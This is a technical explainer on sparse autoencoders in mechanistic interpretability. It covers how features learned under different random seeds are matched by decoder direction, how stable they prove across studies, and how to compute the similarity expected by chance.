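# Matching Sparse Autoencoder Features Across Random Seeds and Testing Whether the Matches Are Real

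## Sparse autoencoder features and what a random seed changes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of learned directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope each direction stands for something a person can recognize, such as text in Arabic script or a percent sign after a number. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks compute by studying their internal parts. Training starts from random numbers, so two SAEs trained on the same activity but from different random numbers learn sets of directions that only partly agree. Anyone who wants to treat a direction in one SAE as the same as a direction in the other has to pair up the two sets and then check that the pairs are real.

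### How an SAE encodes and decodes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector, from the previous layer's vectors. In GPT-2 small, an older language model often used in this research, each vector has 768 entries. The vision encoders discussed below work in much the same way, with image patches in place of words.

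The vector's entries are hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. An SAE therefore usually has many more features than the vector has entries. The paper focuses on an SAE with 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons.

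Write x for the activation vector of one token. An SAE handles it in two steps. The encoder computes a nonnegative number, the code, for every feature k:

zₖ(x) = max(0, wₖ · x + βₖ)

Here wₖ is the feature's encoder row, a vector as long as x, and βₖ is its bias. The function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, turns every negative result into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the codes:

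x̂ = b + Σₖ zₖ(x) dₖ

The vector dₖ is the decoder direction of feature k, normally of length one, and b is a bias that all features share. (Some researchers subtract b from x before encoding, which amounts to a different choice of βₖ.)

A toy case with two entries and three features shows the arithmetic. Let b be zero and take these values:

| Feature | Encoder row w | Bias β | Decoder direction d |
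|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1.5, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −3 | (0.6, 0.8) |

For the activation (4, 4), feature 1 gets 4 − 3 = 1. Feature 2 gets −6 + 4 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Feature 3 gets 8 − 3 = 5. The decoder then computes 1 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 4), which matches the original activation. For the activation (2, 0), only feature 1 fires, with code 2, and the reconstruction is again exact, although real SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately.

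A feature's encoder row and bias determine when it fires and how strongly, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The equations don't require a particular encoder row and bias to go with a particular decoder direction. Suppose we swap the encoder rows and biases of features 1 and 3 but leave the decoder directions alone. On the input (2, 0), feature 1 no longer fires, and feature 3, which didn't fire before, now adds (1.2, 1.6). If we compared only decoder directions, the altered SAE would look identical to the original.

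Training adjusts all these numbers to make x̂ close to x while keeping most codes at zero, and the two common designs produce those zeros differently. The ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a constant times the sum of the codes, so every active feature increases the loss. The TopK SAE keeps the K largest codes on each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Llama Scope* (2024), which covers SAEs for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, describes this design. In the toy case with K = 1, only feature 3 would stay active on (4, 4), and the reconstruction would be (3, 4).

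### Contribution and ablation

The product zₖ(x) dₖ is the feature's contribution to that token. For feature 3 on (4, 4), it is (3, 4). Ablating a feature means subtracting its contribution from every token at that layer and running the rest of the model on the result. In the toy case, ablating feature 3 replaces (4, 4) with (1, 0). The resulting change in the model's output measures what the feature does there.

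Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, subtracts a feature's contribution from the original activation, which leaves in place whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct (between 4.5% and 10.5% of the layer's variance for Li's SAEs). Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measure how much a group of features matters to a language model by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out that group. This introduces the SAE's reconstruction error along with the edit, so effect sizes from the two procedures are not directly comparable.

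Li also carried out the exchange from the toy case on real SAEs, trained on layers of the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li copied each SAE, keeping every decoder direction but moving the encoder rows and their biases to other features, then ablated a feature in the original and the feature with the same direction in the copy. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes in the output, summed over a set of images, was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. None of the 640 pairs passed, although the decoder directions in each pair were identical. The copies are artificial, and two SAEs trained in the normal way will rarely differ this much in when their features fire, but the test shows that a decoder direction alone does not determine what a feature does.

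### Why index numbers carry no information

Features from two runs can't be matched by index, so feature 12 of one run need not correspond to feature 12 of the other. The decoder adds up the features' contributions, and their order doesn't change the sum. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that permuting the encoder rows of an SAE and rearranging the decoder directions to match makes the weights look very different but leaves the function and its features unchanged. The toy case has six such orderings, and each SAE of 32,768 features that Paulo and Belrose trained has 32,768 factorial.

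Training does not favour any particular ordering of the features. In Li's recipe, each decoder direction starts as a random draw scaled to length one, each encoder row starts as a copy of its decoder direction, and the biases start at zero. A feature's place in the list therefore depends on the random draws. Runs that share their initial weights are an exception, but they have other problems.

A ReLU SAE's features can also be rescaled without changing its output, as Paulo and Belrose mention in a footnote. If a feature's encoder row and bias are multiplied by a positive number s and its decoder direction is divided by s, its code grows by the factor s but its contribution stays the same. With s = 2, feature 3 of the toy case has encoder row (2, 2), bias −6 and direction (0.3, 0.4). On (4, 4) its code is 10 and its contribution is still (3, 4). Raw codes from two runs would then be on arbitrary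 scales.

The usual remedy is to fix every decoder vector at length one, which removes the freedom to rescale. Without this constraint, *Llama Scope* explains, the network could also lower the L1 penalty by shrinking its codes and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate, which would not make the SAE any sparser.

Li tested both symmetries together using a second kind of copy, with the features reordered and each one rescaled by a random factor. A matching procedure that used only the angles between decoder directions recovered the order every time, and all 640 pairs passed the ablation comparison.

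The rescaling argument does not always hold for TopK SAEs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) notes that TopK couples the features' activations, because whether a feature survives depends on the size of the others' codes. Rescaling a single feature can therefore change what a TopK SAE computes. In the toy case with K = 1, rescaling feature 1 with s = 10 raises its code on (4, 4) from 1 to 10. This exceeds feature 3's code of 5, so TopK selects feature 1 instead and the reconstruction changes from (3, 4) to (1, 0). Reordering the features still leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but rescaling does so only if every feature gets the same factor or TopK happens to select the same features as before.

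Definitions of "the same dictionary" allow these freedoms, sometimes too generously. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that the field should prioritize consistency across runs, count two dictionaries as equivalent if their feature vectors agree up to a permutation and a nonzero scaling factor for each feature. This permits negative factors, which is too lenient for an SAE with nonnegative codes, because a feature that adds the opposite direction on the same tokens has the opposite effect.

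### Three things called a seed

A seed is the number from which a computer generates a sequence of random numbers. In the SAE literature, "seed" can refer to the randomness used to set an SAE's initial weights, to choose or order its training data, or to train the model under study. Papers that report results "across seeds" differ in which of these they vary.

Paulo and Belrose vary only the initial weights. Their main pair of SAEs, on the small language model Pythia 160M, was trained on the same data in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues do the same on a larger scale, training 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with one shared seed for sampling activations. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) use one seed to set both the initial weights and the samples of text. Li's seed sets both the initial weights and the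 order of the tokens, but the pool of images stays the same.

| Study | Model under study | SAE's initial weights | SAE's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M (main pair) | differ | same data, same order |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 (main setting) | differ | same data, same order |
| Braun and colleagues | GPT-2 small | differ | different samples |
| Li | DINOv2 and SigLIP | differ | same images, different token order |

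All four keep the model under study fixed within a comparison. When two runs differ only in their initial weights, any disagreement between them comes from those weights. Paulo and Belrose attribute such disagreement to the many local optima in the training problem, which lead different starting points to different solutions. When the data also differ, a disagreement could come from either the weights or the data, but a feature that recurs has passed a somewhat harder test.

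Bricken and colleagues varied the seed of the model itself and compared SAEs from two one-layer transformers. Two such models may use their neurons differently, so the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other means little. Bricken and colleagues therefore compared features by how strongly each fired on the same text, and the median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart.

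In one of Bricken and colleagues' pairs, both features fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations, and their activations correlate at 0.98. Yet their direct effects on the model's next-token scores are negatively correlated. Bricken and colleagues think this is mostly noise, since both features strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and their effects differ on tokens that were implausible anyway. That seems a fair reading. It also means that a raw comparison of effects can mislead if it gives equal weight to outputs that hardly matter.

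### What depends on a correspondence

Much everyday work with SAEs, such as reusing feature labels, assumes that features carry over from one run to another. Labelling thousands of features is slow even with automated tools, and Song and colleagues point out that without stable features the work must be repeated for each new SAE. Copying a label across a poor match gives the wrong label. In one pair from Paulo and Belrose, with a similarity of 0.27 where 1 means identical directions, an automated pipeline described one feature as responding to definite articles and other common words of legal prose, and its counterpart as responding to punctuation and short connecting words. In another pair, with a similarity of 0.97, it described both features as responding to adverbs of frequency, such as "often".

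Using a feature to edit a model requires a closer match across seeds than labelling the feature does. A label can carry over from one feature to another if both fire on the same inputs. But someone who ablates a feature to change a model's behaviour, and expects the same result from ablating the corresponding feature of a retrained SAE, needs the two features' contributions to agree, and these depend on both the encoder and the decoder. Song and colleagues list steering, unlearning and the removal of bias among the applications in which people assume, often without checking, that features are well-defined and stable.

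The most ambitious use of SAE features is to claim that they belong to the model rather than to one training run. Paulo and Belrose doubt that this is true in general. Only 30% of the features in their largest SAE, trained on Llama 3 8B activations, recurred under a second seed. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to decompose the activations, but not necessarily a complete or unique one. Song and colleagues reply that the right architecture and training can make features much more consistent. The dispute is about how many features recur, and counting them requires a rule for deciding which feature in one run corresponds to which in the other.

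## Matching features by decoder direction

The usual rule pairs features whose decoder directions point the same way. It needs only the weights of the two SAEs, not text to run them on, so researchers can apply it to every feature in a large dictionary. The rule has several steps, and the choices made in them can greatly change the number of matches. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied two versions of the rule to the same small SAEs and matched 48% of the features with one version but fewer than 2% with the other.

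### From two dictionaries to a list of pairs

The first step is to scale every decoder direction to length one, if training has not already done so. The decoder cosine of two features is then the dot product of their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Computing it for every pair gives a matrix with a row for each feature of the first SAE and a column for each feature of the second. Suppose two SAEs with three features each give this matrix:

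| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest entry in each row. A1 and A2 both match B1, with cosines of 0.95 and 0.90, and A3 matches B3 with 0.60. The mean cosine is 0.82, and two of the three matches are above 0.7. B2 has no match, but this does not lower the score.

Hungarian matching uses each feature only once and finds the pairing with the largest total cosine similarity. Of the six possible pairings here, the best matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.85. Swapping B1 and B2 gives the second-highest total, 1.70. The mean is now 0.62, and only one pair is above 0.7. A2 closely resembles B1, but B1 is already matched to A1, so A2 is matched to B2 at a cosine of 0.30.

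Nearest-neighbour matching also gives different results depending on which SAE comes first. If we start from the columns, the best cosines are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60, and the mean is 0.62 instead of 0.82. Jedryszek and Crook average the two results, which would give 0.72 here.

The two methods differ much less on real dictionaries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, both methods matched 97.8% of the features that at least one matched. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matched features hardly changed between methods. Where a feature's nearest neighbour was closer than its Hungarian partner, the Hungarian method had paired that neighbour with another feature, as it does with B1 in the example.

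Computing time and memory are a better reason to prefer one method over the other. The running time of Hungarian matching grows with the cube of the number of features. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported in a blog post that matching two SAEs of 131,000 features this way took 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory. Gerasimov and colleagues, who had to make 95 comparisons for each SAE they examined, used nearest neighbours. One-to-one matching makes more sense for carrying labels or edits from one SAE to another, because it never assigns the same counterpart to two features. But it pairs every feature with something, however poor the remaining options, so its matches need a similarity threshold.

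### The 0.7 threshold

Most studies count a pair as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7. In its post, EleutherAI matched two SAEs twice, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. The group chose this threshold because it excluded over 99% of the features on which the two matchings disagreed. The similarities formed two clusters. Features on which the matchings agreed averaged 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33.

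This is a sensible way to choose a threshold for one pair of TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, but 0.7 may not fall between the clusters for other models. It is also geometrically lenient, because two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and only 49% of the squared length of one lies along the other.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several types of SAE. Raising it reduced the share of recurring features for every type but did not change how the types ranked. The rankings at 0.7 are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

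### Whether the encoder must agree

Comparing only decoder directions would give a perfect score to Li's altered copies, even though their encoder rows were exchanged. Paulo and Belrose guard against such cases by computing two Hungarian matchings, one from decoder directions and one from encoder rows. They call a feature shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

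The stricter rule can leave far fewer matches. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with 1,568 features directly on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. When they fixed the decoder vectors at length one and initialized each encoder row as a copy of its decoder direction, 48% of the features had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some feature of another run, but only 1.7% passed Paulo and Belrose's rule.

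A feature among the 48% can fail the strict rule and still be a true match, because encoder rows can differ without affecting the codes. In MNIST, for example, many pixels near the border are black in every image. If their value is zero, the encoder weights for those pixels never affect a code, and training on the reconstruction error never changes them from their random starting values. Two features can then have a low encoder cosine even though they fire on exactly the same images. Jedryszek and Crook did not test this explanation, but it fits one of their results. A penalty on large weights, which shrinks unused weights, raised the share that passed the strict rule from 1.7% to between 12% and 14%, while the decoder-only share stayed between 43% and 52%.

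Comparing the codes directly avoids the problem. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) matched features of Pythia-70M by decoder direction alone and then checked when they fired. The codes of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while a feature's second-best match had a median correlation of at most 0.03. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares two Hungarian matchings on the image encoder CLIP, one computed from decoder directions and the other from how strongly each feature fired on 50,000 images. For ReLU SAEs, the mean decoder cosine was 0.525 when features were matched by direction and 0.496 when they were matched by firing, and the mean correlation of the codes was 0.42 in both cases. In these two settings, decoder direction was a reasonable guide to which features fire together, although the mean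 correlation of 0.42 shows that many of the CLIP matches were weak.

### Four ways to summarize a comparison

Write dᵢ for the directions of the first SAE, d′ⱼ for those of the second and n for the number of features in each. The simplest summary is the mean maximum cosine, the average of the nearest-neighbour cosines:

mean maximum cosine = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ (dᵢ · d′ⱼ)

The second is the share of features whose match has a cosine of at least 0.7, with or without the encoder requirement. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a third, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It is the mean absolute cosine under the best one-to-one pairing π:

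PW-MCC = (1/n) maxπ Σᵢ |dᵢ · d′π(i)|

PW-MCC depends only on decoder directions and, despite its name, involves no correlation between codes. It has no threshold, so even a poor pair adds to the score. In the example above, PW-MCC is 0.62, of which A2's pair, at 0.30, contributes 0.10. Because PW-MCC uses absolute values, opposite directions count as a perfect match, which is consistent with Song and colleagues' lenient definition of equivalent dictionaries.

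Gerasimov and colleagues' reappearance probability describes a single feature rather than a pair of dictionaries. They train N + 1 SAEs, take a feature from one, and count how many of the other N contain a feature whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. They divide that count by N to estimate the probability. A feature is stable if the estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With N = 95, a stable feature has a match in at least 91 of the other SAEs, and an unstable one in at most 4.

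The same SAEs can correctly be described as sharing three quarters of their features or about half, depending on which of these scores is used. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the average reappearance probability over all features is about 0.75. This equals the average share of matched features over the N comparisons, so a typical second SAE contains a match for three quarters of the features. But only 52% of the features are stable, and about 10% are unstable.

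The number of seeds also affects which features count as stable. Lim and colleagues call a feature stable if it has a match in each of two other SAEs. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.8 passes that test 64% of the time but would almost never reach 91 matches out of 95, so Lim and colleagues' shares of stable features are not comparable with Gerasimov and colleagues' figures.

### How much two runs share

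In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of Pythia 160M's sixth MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Training used 8 billion tokens. By the strict rule, two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features. Both the January 2025 preprint and the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, report this figure. EleutherAI's earlier blog post reports 53% for what appears to be the same set-up and rule, and the published paper does not explain the difference.

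Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of an average SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. If that curve is right, some features would have no match however many SAEs one trained.

Features that fire often tend to recur more across seeds. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the most frequent features had counterparts in all eight other runs and the rarest had none, although many unmatched features fired more often than matched ones. Song and colleagues found a mean cosine similarity of 0.51 for the rarest features of a TopK SAE and 0.96 for the most frequent.

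Gerasimov and colleagues measured the stability of several SAE designs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Their SAEs had 16,384 features and read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Some are variants of the designs described earlier. BatchTopK keeps the largest codes across a whole batch of tokens, HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of K, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each feature. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

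| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
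| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct the activations less well, which Gerasimov and colleagues describe as a trade-off. This trade-off does not fully explain the differences in stability, because SAEs that reconstruct about equally well also differ. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 have almost the same explained variance, but 76% of the ReLU SAE's features are stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's. The JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features reconstructs as well as the TopK SAE with 80 but has about a third as many unstable features. Small differences in the table deserve less weight, because Gerasimov and colleagues report different figures elsewhere in the paper for TopK SAEs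 of this size on the same layer: 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable, compared with 9.8% and 52.2% in the table.

**Number of active features.** Stability falls as K rises, as the TopK rows show, and Paulo and Belrose found the same. Lim and colleagues tested much larger values of K, using SAEs with 8,192 features trained on 512-dimensional vectors from a layer of Pythia-70M. After a billion tokens of training, 64% of the features were stable at K = 64, 56% at K = 128 and 3% at K = 256. Most of the features at K = 256 hardly ever fired, which explains part of the drop, but only about 16% of those that fired regularly were stable.

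**Dictionary size.** Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, and their 30% on Llama 3 8B comes from SAEs with 131,000 features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match under another seed also fell with dictionary size, from 91.8% for 512 features to 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768, although the largest SAEs had twice as many active features per token. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 93% of features matched in SAEs with only 15 features.

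Gerasimov and colleagues' results are less consistent. When they enlarged the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features on layer 4 of GPT-2, the stable share rose from 34% to 39% and the unstable share fell from 22% to 9%. On layer 7 of Gemma-2 2B, the stable share fell from 65% to 59%. On layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. They matched only decoder directions and used residual stream activations, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required encoder agreement and, in their main experiments, used MLP outputs. Either difference might explain why the trends differ, but no experiment has tested them separately.

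**Training length.** Longer training makes SAEs agree more, but the gains shrink. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main TopK design on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share dropped early and then levelled off, falling only from 9.8% at 1 billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

The effect is much larger for short runs. Among the features that Lim and colleagues labelled either stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. This may help explain why two studies of the same layer of Pythia-70M got different results. Jedryszek and Crook found that fewer than 10% of the features in their ordinary TopK SAEs had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with a feature from another run, compared with Lim and colleagues' 64%. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were also twice as large. Lim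 and colleagues note that their SAEs were all trained on the data in the same order, which probably made the features easier to match.

### The dispute over a universal feature list

Paulo and Belrose base their doubts about a universal feature list on the overlap figures and two other findings. SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger, and one run often misses clearly interpretable features that another run finds. Song and colleagues argue that features can be much more consistent. Their leading example is the TopK SAE, the design that Paulo and Belrose found most dependent on the seed. Both groups studied Pythia 160M.

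| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream at layer 8 |
| Features | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Matching | Hungarian, on encoder and decoder | Hungarian, on decoder only |
| Score | Share with both cosines at least 0.7 | Mean absolute cosine (PW-MCC) |
| TopK result | 42% | 0.82 |

The two results are not on the same scale. PW-MCC is the mean cosine over all matched pairs, so a score of 0.82 does not mean that 82% of the features recur. Song and colleagues' data do allow a rough conversion. For one pair of TopK SAEs, they report that 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% can be above 0.7. If the mean for this pair of SAEs was also 0.82, at least 54% must be above 0.7 to reach that mean. On decoder directions alone, their SAEs would then share between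 54% and 83% of their features, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

The encoder requirement could account for the whole remaining gap if the true figure is near 54%. If the figure is near 83%, the requirement would have to exclude about half of the decoder matches to account for the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated, so that many exclusions are unlikely, but the MNIST result shows that they can happen.

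Differences in training probably explain much of the rest. Song and colleagues used a dictionary half the size. They also tried values of K from 20 to 640 and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, K = 20. Paulo and Belrose found that fewer features and a smaller K both increase overlap. Song and colleagues also trained on a sixteenth as many tokens, which would tend to reduce it. Their result therefore shows what TopK SAEs can achieve in a favourable setting, and should not be read as typical.

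The two groups also rank the designs in opposite orders. On Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues measured a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK and only 0.47 for the standard ReLU SAE. The gap was smaller on Gemma-2 2B, where they used 65,536 features (0.79 against 0.57). By contrast, Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Features that never or rarely fire are a likely cause. Song and colleagues report that their standard SAE had many of them and that the distribution of its similarity scores peaked at zero. Such features receive little or no training, so they rarely match anything, yet PW-MCC counts them in full. Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs cannot have had many, because under 1% of the features were unstable. The ranking thus seems to depend as much on how well each group trained its ReLU SAEs as on the design.

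Song and colleagues also make a theoretical argument from a theorem about sparse codes. If two TopK SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly, and each encoder recovers the codes from which its decoder built an activation, then their dictionaries must be identical up to order and scale, provided the data contain a rich enough set of examples. The theorem guarantees this for a particular set of K × C(n, K)² examples, where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K features out of n. For 16,384 features and K = 20, that is about 10¹³³ examples, whereas their SAEs were trained on 5 × 10⁸ tokens. A smaller set might be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify whether real activations are rich enough, and they treat their measured scores as empirical evidence only.

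Their experiments with artificial data, where the true features are known, bear more directly on Paulo and Belrose's conclusion. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data built from 80. The SAEs recovered the true features with a mean cosine of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77, because each had spare features that it could use in different ways. Two runs can therefore have low overlap even when both have found the same underlying features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same subspace, which also suggests that runs can differ in individual features while capturing shared structure.

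Paulo and Belrose are still right that the features of a single SAE are not a universal list. Even in Song and colleagues' favourable setting, about 17% of the pairs had a cosine below 0.58, and they concede that perfect universality is hard to achieve on real data. The claim that SAEs diverge as they grow is less certain, because Gerasimov and colleagues found mixed results on dictionary size. High consistency also would not show what the features mean. Song and colleagues point out that a very consistent dictionary can still produce plausible explanations that misdescribe the model.

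## How much similarity arises by chance

Two dictionaries with no features in common still score above zero, because matching pairs each feature with the closest of thousands of candidates. Even if those candidates were random directions, the closest would have a small positive cosine similarity to the feature. The null is the score a similarity measure gives when there are no shared features. Without it, we can't tell whether a mean cosine of 0.35 reflects weak agreement or none.

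### The best of many random directions

The cosine between a decoder direction and a random direction in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, and is as often negative as positive. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is 0.036. This follows from rotating the axes so that the decoder direction lies along the first axis. Rotation leaves angles unchanged, so the cosine is now the first coordinate of the random direction. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average squared cosine is 1/d.

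For large d, the cosine nearly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d, and the chance that it exceeds a value t is roughly exp(−dt²/2). Among F random directions, about F × exp(−dt²/2) exceed t. The largest cosine should lie near the t at which this number falls to one:

F × exp(−dt²/2) = 1, so t = √(2 ln F / d)

For F = 16,384 features in d = 768 dimensions, ln F = 9.70 and t = √(19.41/768) = 0.159. This estimate is slightly high because it omits smaller terms. A fuller calculation gives an average cosine of 0.143 for the best match, about four times the size of a typical cosine.

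| Features | Dimensions | √(2 ln F / d) | Average best cosine | Features with a chance match of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.16 | 0.14 | none |
| 131,072 | 768 | 0.18 | 0.16 | none |
| 16,384 | 100 | 0.44 | 0.39 | none |
| 16,384 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 9% |
| 16,384 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 97% |

Chance similarity depends only weakly on the number of features, which enters through its logarithm, and much more on the number of dimensions. Chance can also raise the average similarity without producing many matches above a threshold of 0.7. In 100 dimensions, random dictionaries have a mean maximum cosine of 0.39, but practically no feature has a match above 0.7.

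A published average is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the layer's width. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs for networks that solve physics equations, reports a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 and interprets it as a sign that different seeds find different but equally valid decompositions. With 1,000 features, nearest-neighbour matching of random directions would average 0.39 in a layer of width 64 and 0.14 in a layer of width 512. A mean of 0.35 would therefore be no better than chance in the narrower layer, but more than twice the chance level in the wider one.

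The null also depends on the measure. Jedryszek and Crook use absolute cosines, so a candidate can match in either its original or its reversed direction. This replaces F with 2F and raises the estimate for GPT-2 from 0.159 to 0.165. Hungarian matching lowers the average a little.

Random dictionaries can pass the rule that encoder and decoder matchings must choose the same partner. If every encoder row starts as a copy of its decoder direction, as in Li's recipe, the two matchings agree on 100% of features before training begins. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the two matchings can agree on a partner while both cosines stay moderate. The strict rule therefore also needs its cosine threshold.

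### When directions fill fewer dimensions

The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly over all d dimensions. If both dictionaries' directions instead come from the same uneven distribution, with a share λᵢ of the variance along axis i, the average squared cosine is roughly Σλᵢ² rather than 1/d. The effective dimension is then 1/Σλᵢ², which equals d when the shares are equal and shrinks as the variance concentrates on a few axes.

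Reducing the effective dimension from 768 to 100 raises the estimate for 16,384 features from 0.16 to 0.44. A null of uniformly random directions in 768 dimensions can therefore be too lenient, because a chance score of about 0.4 would look like strong evidence of shared features.

Language-model activations can be far more concentrated than this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. This happens because a few positions in the vector take enormous values, often on particular tokens. Even at 70%, the effective dimension is at most 1/0.7², or about 2.

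Trained SAEs don't distribute their features in proportion to variance, so putting that number into the formula would be a mistake. In GPT-2, the first component holds 97% of the variance. If random directions followed that distribution, more than four in five would have a match above 0.7. Yet Delisle and Tan found that only about 1% of the features in their SAEs were partly aligned with the component and worked together to reconstruct it. These features matched across seeds at most 2.6% of the time. Removing the component before training changed which features ranked as most important, but the share of all features that matched stayed between 44% and 68%, so the component was evidently not producing the matches at 0.7.

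The spread of the decoder directions themselves is a better guide. Gerasimov and colleagues measured it on GPT-2 with an entropy-based formula. Their unstable features spanned the equivalent of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, and their stable features about 80%. The range for unstable features, about 450 to 500 dimensions, gives an estimated chance level of about 0.20. The real level could be somewhat higher, because the entropy formula usually gives a larger number of dimensions than 1/Σλᵢ² and never a smaller one.

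The chance baseline helps interpret the features that Paulo and Belrose call orphans, which the matching pairs with relatively unrelated features. In EleutherAI's earlier comparison on Pythia 160M, features whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed had a mean similarity of 0.33. A dictionary of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.15, and chance alone would reach 0.33 only if the directions filled about 150 dimensions. If Pythia's dictionaries are spread out like GPT-2's, many orphans really do resemble their partners somewhat, though too little to count as matches.

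### What each null holds fixed

A stricter null copies more of the real comparison and removes only the thing under test. The options differ in what they keep.

| Null | Kept from the real comparison | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random directions | Dictionary size and dimension | No data, no training |
| Directions drawn from the covariance | Also how the variance spreads over directions | No training |
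| SAE with a frozen random decoder | Activations, training recipe, a learned encoder | Decoder directions never move |
| SAE trained on Gaussian data | Covariance and training recipe | All structure beyond the covariance |
| SAE trained on a random model | Text, architecture and training recipe | Everything the model learned |
| Permuted matches | Both trained SAEs | Which features form a pair |

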